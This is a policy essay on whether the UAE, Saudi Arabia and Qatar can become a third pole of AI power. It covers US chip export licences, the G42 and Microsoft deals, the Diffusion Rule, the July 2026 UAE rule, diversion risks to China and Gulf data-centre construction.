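# Will the Gulf states become a third pole of AI power beside the US and China?

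## The Gulf's claim to AI power and how it began

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and, on a smaller scale, Qatar are spending oil and gas money to become places where the world builds and runs artificial intelligence. They are buying processors, building data centres, investing in American AI companies and training their own models. The United States and China lead by a wide margin, and some officials and analysts expect the Gulf to come third. Much depends on the US government, because American companies design the best processors and the government decides who abroad may buy them.

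### Compute, gigawatts and licences

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Operators connect thousands of these chips in data centres. No Gulf state makes them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Developers measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) puts the cost of 1 GW of capacity at $10–20 billion or more. It also cites an estimate that the United States had around 15 GW of AI compute at the start of 2026, about three-quarters of the world's total. A country with a few gigawatts would therefore have a significant share.

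A frontier model is about as capable as the best in the world at the time, so the standard rises every few months. An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences and can attach conditions to them. Most of the politics is about those conditions.

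### The companies and the reasons behind them

Abu Dhabi's push into AI began with G42, a technology company that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan formed in 2018 and now chairs. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so disputes about the company quickly become disputes between governments. G42 develops language models, builds AI applications and invests in data centres. When the investments became too large for one company, G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), formed MGX, an investment company that aims to build a $100 billion portfolio.

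Saudi Arabia followed in May 2025 with Humain, a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Humain took over an Arabic language model from the state data authority and later merged with the AI arm of the oil company Aramco. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which already held sizable AI investments, launched an infrastructure company called Qai in December 2025. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have no joint AI policy, as Alexander points out, and may compete with one another. "The Gulf" here mostly means Abu Dhabi and Riyadh acting separately.

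The UAE's AI ambitions predate the current boom. In 2017 it launched a national AI strategy and made Omar Al Olama the world's first minister for AI, which some people mocked as premature. The strategy aims for global leadership in AI by 2031, but its more specific aims are mostly about hosting AI work and adopting the technology early. *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley, 2024) lists them as a reputation as an AI destination, world-class researchers working with local industries, and the data and infrastructure to make the country a test bed.

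G42, led by chief executive Peng Xiao, also wants to export AI services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. In May 2024 it announced a $1 billion plan with Microsoft for Kenya, including a data centre and research on AI in local languages.

The Gulf states have clear economic reasons to pursue AI. Their oil and gas revenue is volatile and will one day run out. Their economies also rely on large numbers of low-skilled foreign workers, some of whom AI could replace, and data centres give their energy producers another customer at home.

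Saudi leaders make a similar argument under Vision 2030, the kingdom's programme to make its economy less dependent on oil. It calls on the country to "increase our investments in, and lead, the digital economy". Under the national data and AI strategy that King Salman approved in July 2020, the country is to spend five years laying foundations, become a specialist in niche markets by 2030, and lead the industry after that. Dent and Rumley cite a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could contribute more than 12 percent of Saudi GDP and 14 percent of the UAE's by 2030. A consultancy's forecast is weak evidence of what will happen, but hopes for returns this large help explain the spending.

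### Pole or node

People often confuse two claims about Gulf AI power: that the region will become an AI pole, and that it will become a compute node. An AI pole is a state or bloc that can build leading AI, keep it running without another power's consent, and set terms for others. A compute node hosts a large share of the world's AI computing, whoever controls it. Ireland, for example, hosts many American companies' data centres but is not considered a cloud superpower.

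Soliman (2025) makes one of the most optimistic forecasts for the region in *From Crude to Compute*, a paper for the Middle East Institute in Washington. He argues that the six Gulf states could together take 5–10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, creating a third major node of compute after the United States and China. But he expects this node to be "commercially and technically aligned with American firms", and recommends it to Washington as a way to add to American capacity and outpace China in emerging markets. He also wants a formal US–Gulf agreement on AI, partly because the Gulf needs guaranteed access to American chips and talent. A third pole would not need that guarantee, and even Soliman, who advocates the project and whose paper had funding from the General Catalyst Institute, does not claim that the Gulf would be independent.

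Skeptics see the Gulf states as customers and financiers who operate by American permission, because their AI chips need regular replacement. An owner who cannot buy the next generation falls behind within a few years. Dent and Rumley recommend that Washington use this dependence, since each round of upgrades gives it "a continuous channel of influence with a recipient country".

One reasonable reply, from Soliman, is that the dependence is mutual, because American companies need the Gulf's abundant energy and capital. Another is that American leverage lasts only while nobody else can supply comparable chips in bulk. The Gulf is still not independent today, though either mutual dependence or another chip supplier could improve its bargaining position.

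So the useful test is whether the Gulf states control each input to AI. Control here means being able to carry on after another government has said no. Who decides whether chips and their replacements arrive? Who owns and runs the data centres, and whose customers do they serve? Do Gulf investors get a say in AI companies or only a return? Could Gulf laboratories build a frontier model if their American partners withdrew? The UAE first seriously faced the question of control in 2023.

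### The bargain over G42

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had imposed a new licence requirement on some sales of its A100 and H100 chips, then its leading AI products. The requirement covered certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East", according to the filing quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*. Nvidia did not name the countries.

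A general rule followed in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to several groups of countries, effective 17 November. A law firm's list on Mondaq shows all six Gulf states among them. On paper the rule was mild, because officials were to presume approval unless the destination, or the headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent, was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

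The UAE got licences only after months of negotiation, writes Winter-Levy (2025) in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. American officials feared that Chinese institutions would rent chips over the internet from foreign data centres, or build data centres abroad through shell companies.

G42 was the obvious worry. Peng Xiao had earlier run Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati company DarkMatter, which American lawmakers accuse of developing spyware. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2017, according to The Wire China. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Xiao signed an agreement between G42 and the Chinese genomics company BGI. In March 2023 the Commerce Department added BGI subsidiaries to its Entity List of foreign organisations under the tightest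 export restrictions. G42 consistently denied that companies based in China had access to its proprietary information.

American officials spent much of 2023 pressing G42 to cut these ties. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took part in the talks, and the possibility of sanctions came up, according to *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation from that November. *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Xiao first responded to the investigation by saying he had not finished reading it.

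Within about a week, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted. He said that G42, as a commercial company, had to choose.

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He asked her department to consider adding G42 and thirteen named subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February any decision not to list one of them. Gallagher was concerned about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to users Washington has not approved. American companies such as Microsoft and Dell were doing business with G42, and he thought their technology could pass through it to Chinese affiliates, or that Huawei could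 gain access to G42's computing as a partner. Some of his claims rest on documents that the committee reviewed but did not reproduce in the letter, so outsiders cannot easily check them, but G42's business links to Huawei and BGI were well documented.

In February G42's investment arm said that it had sold all its holdings in China. But in July Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, would take on the China investments. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and Lunate, so the investments would remain under him.

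Meanwhile, the Biden administration had decided to keep close ties with G42. On 16 April 2024, G42 (2024) and Microsoft jointly announced that Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Under the terms Microsoft (2024) published, Microsoft received a minority stake, and G42 committed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they drew up in close consultation with both governments. It requires the companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, and customer checks.

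Smith bases his case for the deal on trust, most fully in Microsoft (2025). He argues that chips and models will move between countries only if governments trust each other, which requires clear rules and a compliance system that outsiders can audit. He adds that Microsoft consulted members of both parties in Congress while drafting the agreement and changed it in response. Microsoft and the Biden administration also made the strategic argument that the deal drew an important swing state away from Chinese suppliers and put that state's AI build-out under the oversight of a large American company. Microsoft also had a growing market to gain, and Smith is open about the benefit to its shareholders.

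Critics doubted that the break with China was real or would last. In July 2024 the Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the White House for an intelligence review of the ties between China and G42, including its affiliates. Days later the Select Committee visited the UAE, but the Emirati ambassador in Washington had its meetings cancelled at the last moment. Politico then reported that Microsoft intended to scale back the sensitive technology it would share. Dent and Rumley point out that even if a country tries to confine its work with China to one sector, the way Chinese companies operate abroad makes that separation hard to maintain.

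Another weakness in the arrangement is that the companies responsible for compliance also earn money when the chips arrive. The government licence was the real safeguard, and its conditions were strict. When the administration later cleared exports for a Microsoft facility in the UAE, it denied access to China, Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions, GZERO Media reported.

To qualify for advanced US chips, the UAE let the US government influence its suppliers, its investments and who could enter its data centres. Semafor reported in September 2024 that G42 had begun to receive Nvidia's H100 chips. By then G42 had built new data centres with Western hardware, removed Chinese parts from older ones, banned Chinese nationals from the new sites and hired US government contractors to inspect their security. The first returns were modest. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft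 accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the country, an ageing model by then.

### The Diffusion Rule

Negotiating country by country was slow, and officials wanted general rules. A rule in September 2024 let foreign data centres apply for vetted status and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the much broader Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen allies could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries could buy essentially none, and everyone else fell into a middle tier with limits. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists every Gulf state in the middle tier.

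The main limits come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the detail on American cloud companies comes from Winter-Levy.

| Route for chips into a Gulf state | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 advanced GPUs per order, with no licence and no effect on the national cap |
| Buyers without vetted status | 50,000 GPUs for the whole country |
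| The same, after a government-to-government arrangement with Washington | 100,000 GPUs for the whole country |
| A vetted local company, such as G42 if it qualified | 320,000 GPUs over two years, outside the national cap |
| A vetted American cloud company | No more than 7 percent of its worldwide compute in any one middle-tier country |

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling. The basic national cap therefore comes to roughly 70 megawatts, and a vetted company's allowance to about 450. American cloud companies could add much more capacity, but they would control it. To earn the larger allowance, a local company had to make verifiable security commitments and promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. The administration had designed the rule to let the Gulf host AI computing without becoming a third pole.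 The White House said the system as a whole would spread American technology while "keeping frontier training at home".

Industry strongly opposed the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Smith had argued for conditional access to the UAE but objected to the tiers. The National (2025) reported his warning that placing the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many other friendly countries in the second tier would have serious consequences. Critics usually argued that rationed customers would turn to China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule could create what it was meant to prevent, a rival set of AI technologies led by China.

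The administration answered that China had few chips to offer. Winter-Levy noted at the time that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and that Chinese companies were still smuggling in and stockpiling Western ones. On the evidence of January 2025, the administration had the better argument, at least for projects on the scale the Gulf planned. But the argument relied on a temporary shortage, and Winter-Levy expected US leverage to weaken as Chinese production grew.

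Companies never had to comply with the limits. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would rescind the rule. The licence requirement of October 2023 remained in force, and Microsoft needed new approval in September 2025 before it could ship more chips to the UAE.

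## American chip licences and the fear of leaks to China

With the Diffusion Rule gone, each Gulf government had to negotiate its own access to chips. On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would be the largest outside the United States, and G42 would lead a consortium with American partners.

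The two governments also agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) requires the campus to meet American security standards. According to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE will in exchange invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and protect US technology from diversion. Matching a finished 5 GW campus would take $50–100 billion or more at the building costs Alexander gives.

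Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Of these, 400,000 would go to American companies' projects in the UAE and 100,000 to G42, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American companies would therefore control four-fifths of the new chips even in the most generous version of the plan.

### The case for selling

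David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the main argument for the deals. In remarks carried by Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he said that if Washington turned the Gulf states away, they would buy from China, creating a "Huawei Belt and Road". He also wanted Gulf money to pay for American AI infrastructure rather than Chinese. The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered the security worries by pointing to "strong security guarantees" in the agreement.

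Some officials in the same administration disagreed. NDTV described a rift between China hawks and supporters of the deals. Sacks's side argued that the American lead in chipmaking was shrinking and that Washington should win these markets while it could. An unnamed official quoted by Just Security warned that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE instead of the United States.

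Critics of the Diffusion Rule had made the same argument, but China's chip shortage still undercut it in 2025. ChinaTalk pointed out that every chip China sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. The Biden administration had already licensed some chips for the UAE, so the disagreement was over quantities and conditions. Sacks's case is stronger over the longer term, because a country that builds its data centres around one supplier's hardware and software will find it expensive to switch.

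The administration hesitated over G42. Its first approvals in autumn 2025 included no chips for G42, and some officials wanted to end the company's direct access, according to press reports summarised by Middle East Eye. G42 responded that it could safely house and own the chips, and cited "gold-standard" measures against diversion in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

The administration relented on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave G42 and Humain approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. It is slightly unclear from the wording whether that limit covered both companies together, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that it was 35,000 each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which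 the statement does not list.

This was a small amount relative to Gulf ambitions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimates that 5 GW could power 2.5 million Blackwell chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip, so each company's allowance would need about 70 megawatts. Earlier the same day, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), and its allowance covered about 6 percent of them.

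### The July 2026 rule

The UAE got much better terms on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register, moves the country into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States, including its help in the war with Iran.

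Chip exports to the UAE still require a licence by default, although some coverage gave the impression that the country could now buy as many chips as it liked. The bureau normally does not enforce this requirement for A:5 countries, but it made an exception for the UAE. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user belong to an approved group.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
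|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed, unless the bureau adds them to the list |

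A company applies to the bureau to join the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The bureau issued the rule without a public comment period, as export control law allows. A later administration could presumably tighten it just as quickly.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives the deadline as 10 April 2027, but the Federal Register gives 6 April both times it states the date. If the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define becoming a US company. It could mean moving the headquarters, incorporating in the United States, or selling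 a majority of the shares.

That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A sale may not be enough, because Microsoft already owns a minority stake and the bureau evidently did not think that this made G42 American. The company has four months left to find a structure that satisfies Washington, get an extension, or apply like any other company.

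None of these routes gives Abu Dhabi secure control. G42's chip supply depends on a decision by three American officials if the company stays Emirati, while becoming American would put the UAE's main AI company under American owners, or at least American law. The countries usually described as AI powers do not have to give up control of their leading company to get hardware.

Saudi Arabia got none of this. Ata notes in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE is the first Arab country with A:5 status. The list of approved buyers covers only the UAE, and Humain still needs licences. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if Washington offers other Gulf states similar treatment, in which case Riyadh might face the same demand about ownership.

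### Smuggling, remote access and know-how

American opponents of these sales worry most about China. Chips could leave the Gulf, Chinese customers could rent them there, or Gulf companies could pass on what they know. Safeguards against one of these risks do little to prevent the others.

Smuggling is probably the least serious risk at a large campus. Sacks told The National (2025) that the chips come in machines more like mainframe computers, not the "diamonds in a briefcase" people imagine. Removing thousands of them from a guarded building unnoticed would be hard, especially if inspectors visit. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 has its own system for tracking chip use. An American official called that system "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026).

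But smuggling does happen elsewhere. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The UAE is also one of the world's busiest trading hubs, and the July rule mentions the danger that illicit procurement networks will exploit its ports and airports. Chips are therefore more likely to leak through a small reseller than through a G42 data centre, so it makes sense to keep the licence requirement for unlisted companies.

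Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Sam Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to pay more attention to end-use checks after Huang's resignation.

Remote access, or renting chips over the internet, is harder to stop because the chips never move, so an inspector who counts them finds none missing. When the Gulf deals were announced, Axios noted in *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) that it was unclear who would be allowed to use the chips. According to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026), critics of the July rule still feared that G42 would rent capacity to Beijing.

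Chinese laboratories have already used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, and one of them, Moonshot, depends heavily on this access. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

The main safeguards are customer screening and American operators. Sacks promised that American cloud companies would own and run "the vast majority of the compute" in the UAE, which would at least leave most of the screening to companies that US authorities can easily punish. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has also required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

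This closes much of the gap on paper, but in practice a data centre's operator has to know who its customers are, and a Chinese developer can rent through a reseller or a company registered in a third country. Small rentals could also add up while each stays below the level that counts as significant. A good operator can spot some of this from payment records and the size and length of a job. It also has to be willing to turn down a large customer, which is easier when the rest of its capacity is already rented.

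The most serious published allegation against G42 is that it transferred know-how to Huawei. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned of the transfer in 2022. According to the paper's sources, it included software to optimise the flight of missiles, and China used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles.

The FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, calls G42's involvement unconfirmed. It was also unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law, as Middle East Eye notes. Because all this happened before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, it is evidence about the company's judgment in 2022 more than about its controls in 2026.

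Still, chip tracking would not have prevented it. People can take software out on a laptop or share it through a joint project, and the engineers who wrote it can change jobs. G42's ban on Chinese nationals at its new sites helps a little, as do American rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners. But those rules cover American technology, and as Gulf companies develop more of their own, Washington will have less legal say over what they share. FDD suggests suspending technology transfers to the UAE while intelligence agencies review the case, and possibly revoking existing licences.

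### Opposition in Congress

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the July rule as soon as it appeared, raising concerns about both China and money. She called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* covers the financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family, relying largely on press investigations, above all one by the Wall Street Journal. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. At least $187 million went up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, whom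 Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. Later, MGX used World Liberty's dollar-linked cryptocurrency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

The Democrats list ten later policy steps that helped the UAE and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Their evidence is mostly timing, and some of the steps have other explanations. Rescinding the Diffusion Rule, for example, freed well over a hundred countries from its limits, and most of the American industry wanted the rule gone. The sentence on MGX, which the bureau added in July after the report came out, is harder to explain. In it, the bureau promises favourable treatment to one named investment company without giving a reason.

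In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. The White House defended the original deal in similar terms, saying that it would spread American chips and models and that the UAE had made "historic commitments" on security. These are reasonable answers to the fear of diversion, but they do not address the allegation about motive. That allegation also creates a risk for Abu Dhabi, because a future administration may want to reopen anything that looks like a favour from this one.

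Some Republicans want tighter controls too. In November 2026 John Moolenaar, who succeeded Mike Gallagher as chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called for chip controls in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers had moved to add three measures in July, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The final text was due within days.

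The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. This power may have little effect on the UAE's approved buyers, because they do not need licences.

The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf more directly. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism, such as location tracking or inventory checks, for advanced chips shipped abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and on-site audits, which are only one of several options, would not have to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the second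 point is sound because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines China needs to make advanced chips. If it works, Huawei will have less to offer the Gulf, and Washington will keep its bargaining power there for longer.

### Chinese technology in the Gulf

The Gulf states have kept their ties to China. TAMM, a government services platform in the UAE, runs on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government with a big-data project, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. FDD notes that China has also funded AI projects in the region, from university laboratories to data centres.

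Lawfare recommends that Washington make Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones as a condition of the chip deals, though it concedes that a full break with Chinese AI is unrealistic. The existing commitments are narrower. The UAE agreed to guard American technology, and G42 agreed to stop buying Chinese hardware, but neither government made a government-wide promise to stop using Chinese services.

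This is a limited hedge. A Chinese cloud service can keep a government website running, and buying it shows American negotiators that they have competitors. Chinese models with freely downloadable weights are a better fallback, because nobody can take them back once they are downloaded. But a country still needs AI chips to run them, and far more to train a rival model. No Chinese company has shown that it could replace the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in the Gulf's plans.

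Hedging is also risky, because every contract with Huawei or Tencent gives people like Warren and the analysts at FDD another argument for cutting off American chips. Abu Dhabi has far more to lose from that than from the end of a Chinese cloud contract. The pressure on G42 will be strongest before April, while it is asking Washington to treat it as an American company.

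## Data centres: power, customers and the Iran war

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 11 GW of AI data centres between them, and very little of it is running.

| Stage | UAE: the Abu Dhabi campus | Saudi Arabia: Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW | More than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Chips permitted | No licence needed for the main American cloud companies, or for G42 until April 2027 | The equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 70 MW |
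| Under construction or contract | 200 MW, the first part of Stargate UAE | 84 MW with Nvidia; another 100 MW out to tender |
| Known to be running | Nothing by late November 2026 | First chips arrived in January 2026; total unclear |

### What has been built

Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts its cost at $30 billion. The opening of the first 200 MW has slipped a little. UAE Preferred's promotional page *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave the third quarter of 2026, but by September the G42-backed developer, Khazna, was aiming for the fourth, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the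 Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company disclosures. On 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still gave the site's current power as zero and projected 200 MW for December. But its latest satellite image is a year old and shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of more, so Epoch AI extrapolated the December date from the pace of work in 2025. It also compared the site with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late. Epoch AI expects the Stargate site to reach its full 1 GW around January 2028, and thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

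OpenAI has cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites, and the first phase of the campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE.

Humain is further behind, and it has raised its target. In September it was aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). By November the figure was 3 GW (Arab News, 2026, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those for ordinary cloud computing, came to 467 MW in early 2026. To reach 3 GW, Humain would have to build more than six times that capacity in about four years.

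Humain's largest named project is a 500 MW data centre with xAI, which Elon Musk announced in November 2025. Humain's October 2026 expansion deal with Nvidia is smaller but has a schedule. About 27,000 GPUs, needing up to 84 MW, are due in phases from the end of 2026, with the large deployments starting in mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of it (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The same month, Humain invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh for an estimated $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). It hasn't chosen a builder yet, so the Riyadh centre probably won't open before 2028.

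In November the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund lent Humain $667 million. The loans pay for about 25 MW of chips, and for substations and grid connections that can supply up to 1 GW. Connecting the power first makes sense because grid equipment takes years to arrive and chips go out of date. But most of that capacity will sit unused until someone funds the rest of the chips.

Qatar's plans are vaguer. Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield formed a $20 billion joint venture, which Alexander takes to imply several gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1 GW, including chips. At that price, $20 billion would buy about half a gigawatt.

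Some rankings have counted such plans as if they were finished. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reported on a ranking by TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, that put the UAE second in the world and China behind both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The ranking credited the UAE with 6.4 GW. An industry association had counted about 1 GW of data centres in the whole Gulf at the end of 2024, some of it unfinished and most of it not for AI.

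### How much compute that is

Alexander cites an estimate from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which implies that the world had about 20 GW of AI compute at the start of 2026. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be 1 percent of that. The same forecast puts the United States at 50 GW by 2028. A finished 5 GW campus would equal a tenth of that, but the developers have given no completion date.

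Other estimates of the world total differ, partly because they don't all cover the same facilities. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Computing power can also be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI found just over 15 million worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Stargate UAE to have 253,000 H100-equivalents.

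| Estimate | World total | Share of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 20 GW | 1.0% |
| Europe 2031 | 30 GW | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | 15 million H100-equivalents | 1.7% |
| Stanford HAI | 17.1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5% |

The shares are higher in H100-equivalents because the site will get new chips, which do more work per watt. But all these totals are about a year old. Stanford HAI found that world compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the first phase will open with about half a percent of world compute.

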